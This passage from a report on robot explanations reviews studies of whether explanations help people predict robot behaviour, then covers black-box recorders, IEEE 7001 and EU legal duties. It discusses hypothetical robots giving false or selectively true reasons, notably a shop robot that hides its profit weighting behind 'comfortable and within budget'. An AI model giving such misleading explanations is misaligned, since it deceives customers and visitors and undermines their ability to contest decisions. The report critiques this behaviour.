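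A short first answer also leaves room for follow-up questions. The two-stage system could keep the full explanation and use it if the listener wanted more. The links in the causal log could also help, although Galeas and colleagues have so far used only direct causes. If the guide robot kept a similar log, "Why the ramp?" would lead to the refused entry to the lift, and "Why couldn't we get in?" would lead to the passenger count and the limit of two. The software would need to remember which event the visitor was asking about, or it might treat her second question as one about a different lift.

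The robot should not prolong a conversation for its own sake. In *See You Later, Alligator*, some participants felt obliged to keep answering a robot's repeated questions, and one described feeling guilty after a ten-turn exchange. A guide robot could offer more detail once and then let the visitor go to her ward.

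## Whether explanations help people understand the robot

A person can receive a true, short and well-timed explanation and still be unable to predict what the robot will do next. Researchers have to test people to find out whether an explanation helped, and the result depends on what they measure. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues) separates judgements of the explanation itself from its effects on the listener, such as their opinion of the robot and beliefs about how it works.

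### Six measures

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate whether the explanation was clear, complete or detailed enough | A false explanation can score well |
| Self-reported understanding | People rate how well they understand the robot | They may be mistaken |
| Accuracy of the mental model | People answer questions about how the robot works, and researchers mark the answers | People may know a fact without being able to apply it |
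| Prediction | People say what the robot would do in a new situation | They may guess, or be right for the wrong reason |
| Trust | People rate how dependable the robot seems | The robot may not deserve it |
| Reliance that matches reliability | Researchers compare when people follow the robot with when it is right | It takes many decisions, including some robot errors |

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what a person does. Suppose the hospital guide robot uses its camera to count the people in a lift and is right nine times out of ten. A visitor who always accepts the count will be right just as often but will never catch an error. Her reliance matches the robot's reliability if she tends to accept the correct counts and question the wrong ones. She can do this only if the robot tells her what it counted. Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies.

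None of these measures shows whether an explanation is faithful, so engineers still need the tests described earlier.

### Satisfied visitors, wrong predictions

A hypothetical experiment shows how satisfaction ratings and prediction tests can give different results. Researchers stop 60 visitors whom a guide robot has just led up a ramp. Twenty heard no reason for the route, 20 heard that the ramp was more comfortable for them, and 20 heard the true reason, that the lift had three people in it and the ramp was quicker than waiting. Each visitor rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5, then predicts whether the robot will take the ramp or the lift tomorrow if the lift arrives with three people inside, and if it arrives empty.

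| What the visitors heard | Average satisfaction | Right about the crowded lift | Right about the empty lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 2.8 | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| "The ramp is more comfortable for you" | 4.3 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| The true reason | 4.2 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The false reason raises satisfaction by 1.5 points, but fewer people correctly predict that the robot will take an empty lift. If the researchers had asked only about the crowded lift, the two explanations would have seemed equally helpful. A prediction question is useful only if people who believe the false reason would answer it differently from people who know the true one.

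### Predicting what an LLM will answer

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern with real explanations. Twenty-eight volunteers saw yes/no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, along with GPT-4's answers. They then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of each question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The instructions called the model a "robot", but the study was entirely in text.

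With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose most on questions with added background facts, from 76% to 82%, and fell from 56% to 54% on one set of questions written by an LLM.

The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, because people could use it to work out the answer. Other explanations contained a convincing detail that did not determine GPT-4's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Some people abandoned a correct prediction after reading such a detail.

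Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate what a model will do, but acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects reliably. The increase in confidence is much clearer than the increase in accuracy. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may account for part of either change.

The researchers also gave the prediction task to two LLMs, whose accuracy improved by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average. One of the LLMs matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. Engineers who tested a robot's explanations on an LLM instead of on visitors could therefore greatly overestimate how much visitors would learn from them.

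### Live explanations in a university entrance hall

People listening to a robot are usually less patient than volunteers at a screen. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested explanations on passers-by. They left an ARI, a robot with a tablet, unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. It tried to start conversations with people who came in.

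The robot scored each person it detected. It estimated their engagement from their distance and whether they were looking at it, then multiplied that estimate by its confidence that it had detected their body correctly. It waved at and greeted the person with the highest score if that score passed a threshold. Otherwise, it gave a general greeting.

Anyone who walked up and agreed to take part saw a photograph of the robot's latest decision on the tablet, with the people in it labelled by letter. The software then showed one of three texts, chosen at random:

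- a description of the decision, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me"
- the description and a reason, such as "because they were looking at me"
- the description, the reason and a counterfactual statement, such as that the robot would otherwise have tried Person B

The software searched a causal model of the robot's decision to find the reasons, then put them into words using phrases written by people. It did this live, from the real encounter.

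The participant then had to imagine that someone called Bob was also there, and predict what the robot would do if one fact about Bob were different. They chose one of three predictions or "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. In total, 115 people took the test, and the researchers excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once.

| Text on the tablet | People | Average score | Correct answers minus wrong ones |
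|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 30 | 0.06 | About 2 |
| Description and reason | 31 | 0.23 | About 7 |
| Description, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | About 1 |

Love and colleagues report that people who saw a reason predicted significantly better than those who saw only a description, and that adding a counterfactual statement removed the benefit. But the groups differ by only five or six answers. Because individual scores varied so much, a simple comparison of the averages would fall well short of statistical significance. The result therefore depends on the researchers' statistical model, and other teams need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the finding.

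If the result holds, it affects how much a robot should say. A counterfactual gives the listener more information, but Love and colleagues suggest that it may have been too much to take in. It may also have given a false impression of the robot's intentions. If people read that the robot would have greeted C had C seemed more engaged, they might conclude that it preferred C and settled for A. The guide robot might do better to explain that the lift was too full, and add "With two people inside, I would have taken it" only when visitors ask.

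The wording may also have been a problem. Some explanations said the robot was not confident in its detection of a person's "skeleton", meaning the body position it inferred from the camera image. Few museum visitors would understand that. People scored highest when the explanation and question were about distance (0.37) and slightly below zero for the robot's other three variables, though the differences between variables were mostly not significant. One of those three was whether a person was looking at the robot, which anybody can see, so a visible cause is not always easy to reason about.

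The participants had chosen to approach the robot, and most were probably students of science or engineering. Immediately after reading the explanation, they answered one question about the variable it mentioned. The experiment therefore can't show whether a bystander would remember the reason or apply it in a different situation.

### Five weeks with a patrol robot

People who see a robot every day have more chances to learn how it works, but they may also become overconfident. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) tracked 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks in the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare centre. A robot patrolled the patients' rooms and sent an alert to staff phones if it found someone on the floor, someone standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. An "explain me more" button in the phone app gave prewritten explanations.

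Staff filled in a questionnaire before and after a tutorial, and then weekly. It had six multiple-choice questions with five options each, on topics such as how the robot detects a closed door. The researchers counted correct answers to measure what they call objective understanding. To measure subjective understanding, they asked people to rate how sure they were of each answer from 1 to 7, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

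Nineteen people completed the questionnaire both before and after the tutorial. The table separates questions that the tutorial covered from those it did not.

| Questions | Self-rated understanding, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | 0.14 → 0.53 | 13% → 42% |
| Not covered | 0.16 → 0.41 | 24% → 30% |

People learned some of what the tutorial covered. They also felt much more confident about topics it did not cover, although the small rise in their correct answers on those topics was not significant.

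The gap between self-rated and actual understanding remained once the robot was at work. The longer people had been logged in to the app, the higher they rated their understanding of features they had had no opportunity to learn about (a correlation of .30), and the less often they answered questions about those features correctly (−.40). For features they could have learned about, time logged in correlated with self-rated understanding (.62) but not significantly with correct answers (.10).

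The comparison by weeks worked was less conclusive. People who had worked alongside the robot for a week or less rated their understanding of features they could not have learned about at 0.27 on average, compared with 0.45 among those who had done so for at least a month. The first group answered 20% of questions correctly, the rate expected from random guessing, and the second answered 17% correctly. Neither difference was significant.

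Gebellí and colleagues think that staff guessed at what they didn't know, and that nothing the robot did corrected those guesses. Many people who rated their certainty as moderate also said they had guessed. The researchers recommend keeping people's confidence close to their actual knowledge, because people who suddenly discover how little they understand might become frustrated and stop using the robot.

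Only about 15 people answered each round because of holidays and shift changes. Some of them filled in several questionnaires, so the 67 data points in the correlations came from fewer than 67 people. The study also did not randomly assign staff to receive explanations, so it cannot show how well the explanations worked. It does show that asking people to rate their own understanding is no substitute for testing it. A hospital porter who passes the guide robot every day may feel sure he knows why it avoids the lift, even if he has never heard the reason.

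### Showing people how often a robot succeeds

A robot can also give its success rate to help people judge how much to rely on it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how non-experts read such figures. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose model meant to let a robot perform a wide range of tasks, and VLAs are a common type.

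The researchers recruited 112 people online and kept the data from 101. Each person considered 16 kitchen tasks that robot arms had attempted in published tests, such as moving a bottle to the refrigerator. For each task, they received some, all or none of four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimate of how often it would succeed
- its estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- how often it had succeeded at a similar task
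- how it had failed at a similar task

They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random with odds that matched its real success rate. The robot's supposed estimates were results from real trials, so they were probably more accurate than a working robot's own estimates would be.

People trusted the robot more, and felt more comfortable having it do the task in their home, when the success rates were high. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, but most people still found the descriptions useful (63% for estimated failures and 71% for failures at similar tasks).

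Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. Yet the robots succeeded in about 66% of trials on average, so someone who always expected success would have been right slightly more often. The comparison is rough because the researchers inferred each yes-or-no prediction from people's confidence that the robot would succeed, and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

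Sheidlower and colleagues also gave questionnaires to 14 passers-by in a university lobby who watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. Most of them again considered all four kinds of information useful. Some also wanted to know what a failure would damage, and one worried about a can falling on a ceramic floor. A success rate doesn't include that information, and it doesn't help a visitor identify which one of the guide robot's ten counts is wrong.

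### Wording, length and timing

Unlike a template, an LLM can phrase the same cause in many ways. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) compared explanations generated by a model with scripted ones. Both kinds included the context and the robot's earlier actions. Forty-five people recruited online watched simulated robot failures in an office and tried to identify the problem and a solution. Those who received explanations did significantly better than those who didn't, and the generated explanations worked about as well as the scripted ones.

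Each group had only 12 to 15 people after exclusions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds. Still, the results suggest that a template can be useful if it contains the right facts. An LLM's more natural wording would have to improve understanding enough to justify the risk of changing those facts.

The best length for an explanation is also unclear. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi showed people videos of a robot handling laundry, then asked them to put clips of its actions in order and answer questions about its intentions. On a combined score out of 8, people who saw short captions throughout averaged 7.19, those who saw no captions 6.63, and those who saw detailed captions 5.75. The researchers conclude that short explanations are enough to improve transparency, but none of the differences was statistically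 significant, and the groups had between 6 and 21 people after quality checks. The captions also described what the robot was doing rather than why, and people scored well without them.

People can rate longer explanations more highly. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three conditions and found the highest ratings for the one that balanced detail with clarity. After correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage over one of the other conditions was significant for completeness, but not for sufficient detail or for how dependable the robot seemed. Listeners may value a complete explanation even if they cannot use all of it, as may have happened with the counterfactual statements in the entrance hall.

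Timing also affects ratings. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared a reactive and a proactive system for explaining robot failures. People rated the proactive system's explanations as more understandable and timely, and they trusted that system more and considered it more intelligent. This supports having the guide robot mention the full lift as it turns away, although higher ratings for understandability do not prove that people understood more.

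### Fluent explanations that are wrong

The effect of a false explanation on trust seems to depend on whether people can compare answers. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), a study of written answers from language models, found that people tended to trust an answer whatever type of explanation came with it. When they could compare several answers, they trusted those with explanations more, but false explanations reduced their trust. A visitor standing beside a robot usually hears only one answer, so they can't make this comparison.

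People also responded well to partly invented explanations from Sotomi and colleagues' wheeled robot and the retirement-home system. Neither experiment compared true and false explanations of the same action, so neither can show how much trust people would have lost if they had known the explanations were partly invented.

A stronger test could use the design of *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), in which 29 people tried to predict an agent's next action using explanations from an LLM, a template or a human expert. They also said whether an explanation contained a hallucination, meaning something the LLM had made up. The researchers could therefore tell which false statements people noticed and which they missed. The difference matters for a public robot because visitors may act on a false answer unless they notice the error.

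### Trust with and without understanding

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people calibrate their trust, so that they trust a robot only as much as it deserves. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a good explanation should sometimes lower trust, for instance when it reveals that the robot made the right choice for the wrong reason. They also cite a review that found that people tend to start with little trust in physical robots and gain it with experience, whereas trust in software without a body often starts high and falls. An explanation that increased trust would help a nervous visitor who distrusts a reliable robot.

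Some evidence supports this view. People's trust rose appropriately when Sheidlower and colleagues showed them higher success rates. Explanations helped people diagnose simulated failures, and reasons may have helped people in the entrance hall predict what the robot would do. In the comparisons of written answers, people trusted false explanations less.

One objection to explanations is that they can increase trust without improving understanding. The volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. The nursing staff's experience shows that confidence can also grow through use alone, without an explanation. Seeing a robot's success rate may not prevent overconfidence either. When people were most confident that a robot arm would succeed, the success rate they had seen averaged only about 76%, which Sheidlower and colleagues call a potential miscalibration.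 But expecting success at those odds is sensible, so the figure alone does not prove overtrust.

Many studies measured trust without checking whether it was justified, so they could not show whether explanations help people understand the robot. In *REX* (2024), 162 people online reported more trust and satisfaction when a robot repaired its own failures and explained them. A robot that fixes its mistakes may deserve more trust, but because the study tested repairs and explanations together, it does not show how much the explanations contributed.

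The evidence for calibration is strongest where people received information they could check or compare, such as success rates or several answers side by side. A visitor who hears one fluent reason has much less to judge it by, unless it mentions something she can check, such as the passenger count. The objection is therefore stronger for public robots. To test whether a robot's explanations calibrate trust, designers should include cases where the robot is wrong and record whether people stop following it.

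### LLM robots and public places

The main studies differ in whether an LLM was involved and whether they took place in public.

| Study | System that people judged | Source of the explanations or figures | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love and colleagues | Physical robot without an LLM | Causal search and handwritten phrases | Public entrance hall, unsupervised |
| Gebellí and colleagues | Physical robot without an LLM | Tutorial and prewritten texts | Healthcare unit, with trained staff |
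| Hong and Roth | GPT-4, with no physical robot | GPT-4 | Text only, with volunteers |
| Sheidlower and colleagues, main study | Videos of robot arms, some run by a VLA | Test results and researchers' descriptions | Online |
| Sheidlower and colleagues, follow-up | Physical arm trained for one task, not a foundation model | Researchers' examples | University lobby |

None of these studies tested an LLM-driven robot's explanations in a public place. Spitale et al. and Sotomi et al. used LLMs with physical robots, but neither study tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the robot would do.

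Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the entrance-hall experiment for the guide robot. At the top of the ramp, the robot's tablet would show two equal groups of visitors the true cause of the detour, worded by a template for one group and by an LLM for the other. A third group would get no reason. Software would check the LLM's wording against the log before anyone saw it. Each visitor would then answer one question: "If the lift had been empty, which way would I have gone?"

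## Records and legal duties when a decision is contested

Someone who disputes what a robot did needs a record that an outsider can check, and a rule that requires the operator to use it or hand it over. For example, a visitor suspects that the hospital guide robot led her up the ramp for no good reason, and a bystander says the same robot ran into his leg. A reception robot at a public clinic turns a patient away after judging that she does not qualify for treatment. A log might settle all three disputes, but the operator usually holds it.

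### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted a standard for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the recorder ethical because they think it irresponsible to put social robots among people without one, not because it makes ethical judgements. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* goes further, arguing that the law should require such a recorder in every robot.

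The recorder stores one entry about the robot itself, one that indexes the contents, and a long series about what the robot sensed and did. Several of its fields would help in the three disputes:

| Field | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the person responsible | Where to send a complaint |
| Decision and reason | Whether the robot avoided the lift because it was full |
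| Camera image | Whether three people were really in the lift |
| Touch sensors and motor positions | Whether the robot hit the bystander's leg |
| The robot's replies, as text | What it told the visitor or the patient |

An investigator could compare the last field with the second. If the robot told the visitor that the ramp was more comfortable, but its recorded reason was that the lift was full, the recorder would contain evidence that the explanation was false.

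However, only the first field in the table is compulsory, so a manufacturer could follow the draft without recording any decisions, reasons or images. The suggested timing could also miss evidence. The draft proposes storing motor and short-range sensor values every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds. The guide robot counted the passengers at 14:02:31 and started up the ramp two seconds later, so images from 14:02:25 and 14:02:35 might both miss the open lift. It would be safer to store the image that the robot used for the decision.

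The recorder has limited space, so new entries eventually overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives 17 to 25 hours as the typical span of a flight recorder, and as little as 30 seconds for one in a car. The draft sets no minimum for robots. A recorder that holds 43,200 entries and adds one every 2 seconds would cover one day. If the bystander complained two days later, the record of the collision would be gone unless someone had already copied it.

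Each entry also carries a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, which reveals accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone who altered an entry could calculate a new one. This is a weakness when the complaint is against the operator who holds the recorder.

Data may flow only from the robot to its black box recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues suggest that the recorder could also help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but they admit that letting the robot read from it would break this rule. A robot can avoid the conflict by answering from its ordinary log and leaving the recorder for investigators.

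### Three staged accidents

The RoboTIPS project tested the idea by staging investigations. In July 2022, five volunteers and a Pepper robot acted out an accident in a care setting. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned witnesses and read the robot's data, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, the project staged an investigation without acting out the incident, in which a girl was distressed by her toy robot dog. The investigators found the cause of the dog's behaviour, which in the scenario included a software virus.

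The third case has the fullest account, in Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers played warehouse staff. One wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer lift. He scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, while he was lifting boxes alone, one fell on his face. Two investigators who had not seen either incident interviewed everyone and then read the data from the recorder, which had stored 12 values every second.

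The investigators were confident about the second accident. Every value had dropped to zero when the man fell, which indicated that the exoskeleton had lost power, and the organisers had in fact cut the power as part of the scenario. For the scuffle, the recorder showed no arm movement, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague. But the investigators could not be sure, because a fault had kept the readings from his muscle sensors out of the recorder.

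A broken recorder could also produce the zeros, so Winfield and colleagues recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators found the data hard to understand and asked for software to plot or replay it. They thought they should have read it before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, but warned that people can find data logs persuasive even though the logs show only part of what happened.

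All three cases concerned what had happened to a person or a machine, and none is reported to have involved a robot whose choice came from an LLM or a VLA. If a VLA had steered a robot into the bystander's leg, the reason for that movement could be missing from the recorder, just as it could be missing from an ordinary log.

### Putting questions to the recorder

Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, propose letting investigators question the black box in ordinary language. Their system would work in three steps:

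1. It compares the people, objects and places in the question with those in a knowledge graph built from the robot's knowledge and recorded data, and picks out the relevant part.
2. A neural network designed for such graphs processes that part.
3. A language model writes the answer.

The system also stores the conversation, so that a follow-up question can refer to an earlier one. In an invented example, a robot arm has injured someone. The investigator learns from the system's answers that the robot was working alone, that somebody entered its workspace at 10:29, and that the robot detected unusual forces on the arm at 10:34. These answers don't establish that the arm struck the visitor at 10:34, because neither record identifies what the arm touched. The forces could have come from a jammed part.

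This resembles the log-based answering described earlier, but the stakes are higher because a wrong answer could help decide who pays. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that the language model will reason correctly from the facts it receives, and they report no test of the system. An investigator could use it to find entries quickly but should then read them directly.

The operator can choose which graphs the system searches for each person, so a hospital visitor could ask about her route without gaining access to a patient's records.

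### What IEEE 7001 offers to whom

IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the 2021 standard has five levels for each group of people with an interest in a system. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarise the levels for robots in the draft that preceded it:

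| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor data, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
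| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For investigators, each level includes the ones below it. For users it doesn't, so a robot could answer why-questions without having a manual.

Bystanders get less information than users. At level 1, the robot should be hard to mistake for anything but a machine, and it should identify itself when an interaction begins. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. The paper mentions no why-function for bystanders. The visitor following the guide robot is a user and could benefit from a why-function, but the man the robot bumped into is a bystander and might learn only that it had a camera.

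A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and designers choose higher levels according to the risks. In the paper's example of a hospital cleaning robot, the imaginary manufacturer chooses level 3 for investigators and leaves out the reasons for decisions, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The guide robot also has few behaviours, but at level 3 its log might contain "Chosen: ramp" and nothing about the passengers, so investigating the visitor's complaint requires level 4.

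The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action, so a confabulated reason should not count. But assessors decide if a robot meets a level by checking whether the required property is present. An assessor who pressed the "why" button and heard a fluent answer would still have to compare it with the log to check whether it was honest.

### Who must be told that they are dealing with an AI

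Unlike IEEE 7001, which is a voluntary standard, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is law. Under Article 50, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Amendments that summer postponed other parts of the Act and gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this extra time does not apply to systems that interact directly with people.

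The guide robot and the clinic's robot should therefore already identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious. A wheeled robot is obviously a machine, but a visitor may not know whether software or a remote operator is choosing its words. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on Article 50, which may help with such cases. Identifying the robots as AI still would not explain the ramp to the visitor or give the patient a reason for the refusal.

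### Logs and the right to an explanation

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation from the deployer if all of these conditions hold:

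- The deployer based a decision on the output of a high-risk system used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, other than critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The clinic would have to give this explanation itself, even if its robot had already given a reason at the door. Article 86 does not entitle the patient to a copy of the log.

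Choosing between a ramp and a lift is not an Annex III purpose, so the visitor has no such right. Neither is a café robot's refusal to serve a coffee. Annex III does cover assessing whether someone qualifies for essential public services, including healthcare, when a public authority or someone acting on its behalf uses the system. It probably covers the patient's case, but it would not if a clerk had made the decision and the robot had only announced it.

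The patient may still have a long wait, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, but the right in that article depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so people can hardly use it until those rules apply.

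The high-risk duties apply to robots already on the market only after a significant change to their design. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A public clinic that bought an older model could therefore have until then, while a private company using one for other purposes might never have to comply.

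### Safety records that the injured person cannot demand

A guide robot is also a machine, and the European Union regulates machines under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). As adopted in 2023 and later corrected, it applies from 20 January 2027. If a control system has "self-evolving" behaviour and operates with some autonomy, manufacturers must enable it to record data on its software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year.

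The record exists only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. If the robot's software had learned how to avoid people, the record might show whether it detected the bystander's leg, but he could not demand the record under this rule. The visitor's case is even weaker, because the guide robot follows fixed rules and comparing travel times is not a safety decision. The same goes for the clinic robot's refusal.

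The European Union's Omnibus removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that would have applied the high-risk requirements to it directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements, including ones on logs, to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes, the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full.

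Those new requirements will cover AI that is a safety component or is itself the machine. The Omnibus excludes functions intended solely for convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people or property. The software that counts the guide robot's passengers could be covered if the two-passenger limit exists to prevent crushing, but probably not if it exists to give visitors more room.

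| Rule | Visitor led up the ramp | Bystander hit by the robot | Patient refused treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is an AI | Yes, unless obvious | Only if the robot interacts with him | Yes, unless obvious |
| AI Act logging | Not directly | Not directly | From December 2027, later or never for older models |
| Explanation under Article 86 | No | No | From December 2027, with the same exceptions |
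| Machinery Regulation record | Unlikely | Possibly, for authorities only | Unlikely |

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Under EU data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, the visitor can ask for a copy of the personal data the hospital holds about her, such as a recording of her question. The count of three people in the lift may not be her personal data. The bystander may be able to use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer doesn't.

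### When a shop robot prefers the dearer product

A shop robot may influence a customer by recommending a product partly because the shop earns more from it. For example, it might score trousers out of 10 for how well they suit the customer, then add 0.1 points for each euro of profit. The customer cannot contest this influence without knowing about it.

| Trousers | Suitability | Profit | Total score |
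|---|---|---|---|
| 49 euros | 8.0 | 10 euros | 9.0 |
| 58 euros | 7.5 | 20 euros | 9.5 |

The robot recommends the more expensive pair. When the customer asks why, it says, "They're comfortable and within your budget of 60 euros." Both facts are true, but they also apply to the cheaper pair. A faithful answer would be, "I chose these over the cheaper pair because the shop earns more on them. Going only by what you told me, I'd have suggested the pair for 49 euros." Software could produce that answer by setting the profit bonus to zero and running the comparison again.

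Krivic and colleagues proposed symbolic rules to limit what shop robots recommend. Their constraints include being open about commercial aims and not pressing customers repeatedly after a refusal. They tested a prototype against an LLM working alone, in 200 simulated conversations about trousers. The prototype offered an alternative or a comparison in 68.5% of conversations, compared with 18.5% for the LLM. They describe these offers as guaranteed, although nearly a third of the prototype's conversations had none.

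The prototype also recommended more expensive products, averaging 53.47 euros against the LLM's 49.99, and exceeded the budget in 5% of conversations, which the LLM never did. The average may be higher because the prototype adds 10% to the budget by default when a customer says something like "a bit over is fine". The test did not measure profit margins, so it can't show whether the rules prevent a shop from favouring products with higher margins. No customers took part, and three of the four authors work for Rezolve Ai, the company that hosts the paper. An independent test with real shoppers would be more convincing.

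Offering alternatives is useful but gives the customer little basis for contesting a recommendation. She would need to know whether profit or a promotion affected it, what the robot had assumed about her, and what it would have recommended otherwise. She would also need to know whether the shop had removed cheaper products before the robot compared the rest. The prototype narrows large catalogues before the final comparison, and if a shop used profit to narrow them, rerunning that comparison would not reveal it.

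The AI Act would give this customer little help. Article 50 entitles her to know that she is talking to an AI, but not that the shop's profit influenced the advice, and recommending trousers is not one of the purposes listed in Annex III. According to A&O Shearman, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026. They could bring one against a chain of shops whose robots did not disclose that they were AI, but would probably need other consumer law to challenge robots that covertly favoured the more expensive trousers.
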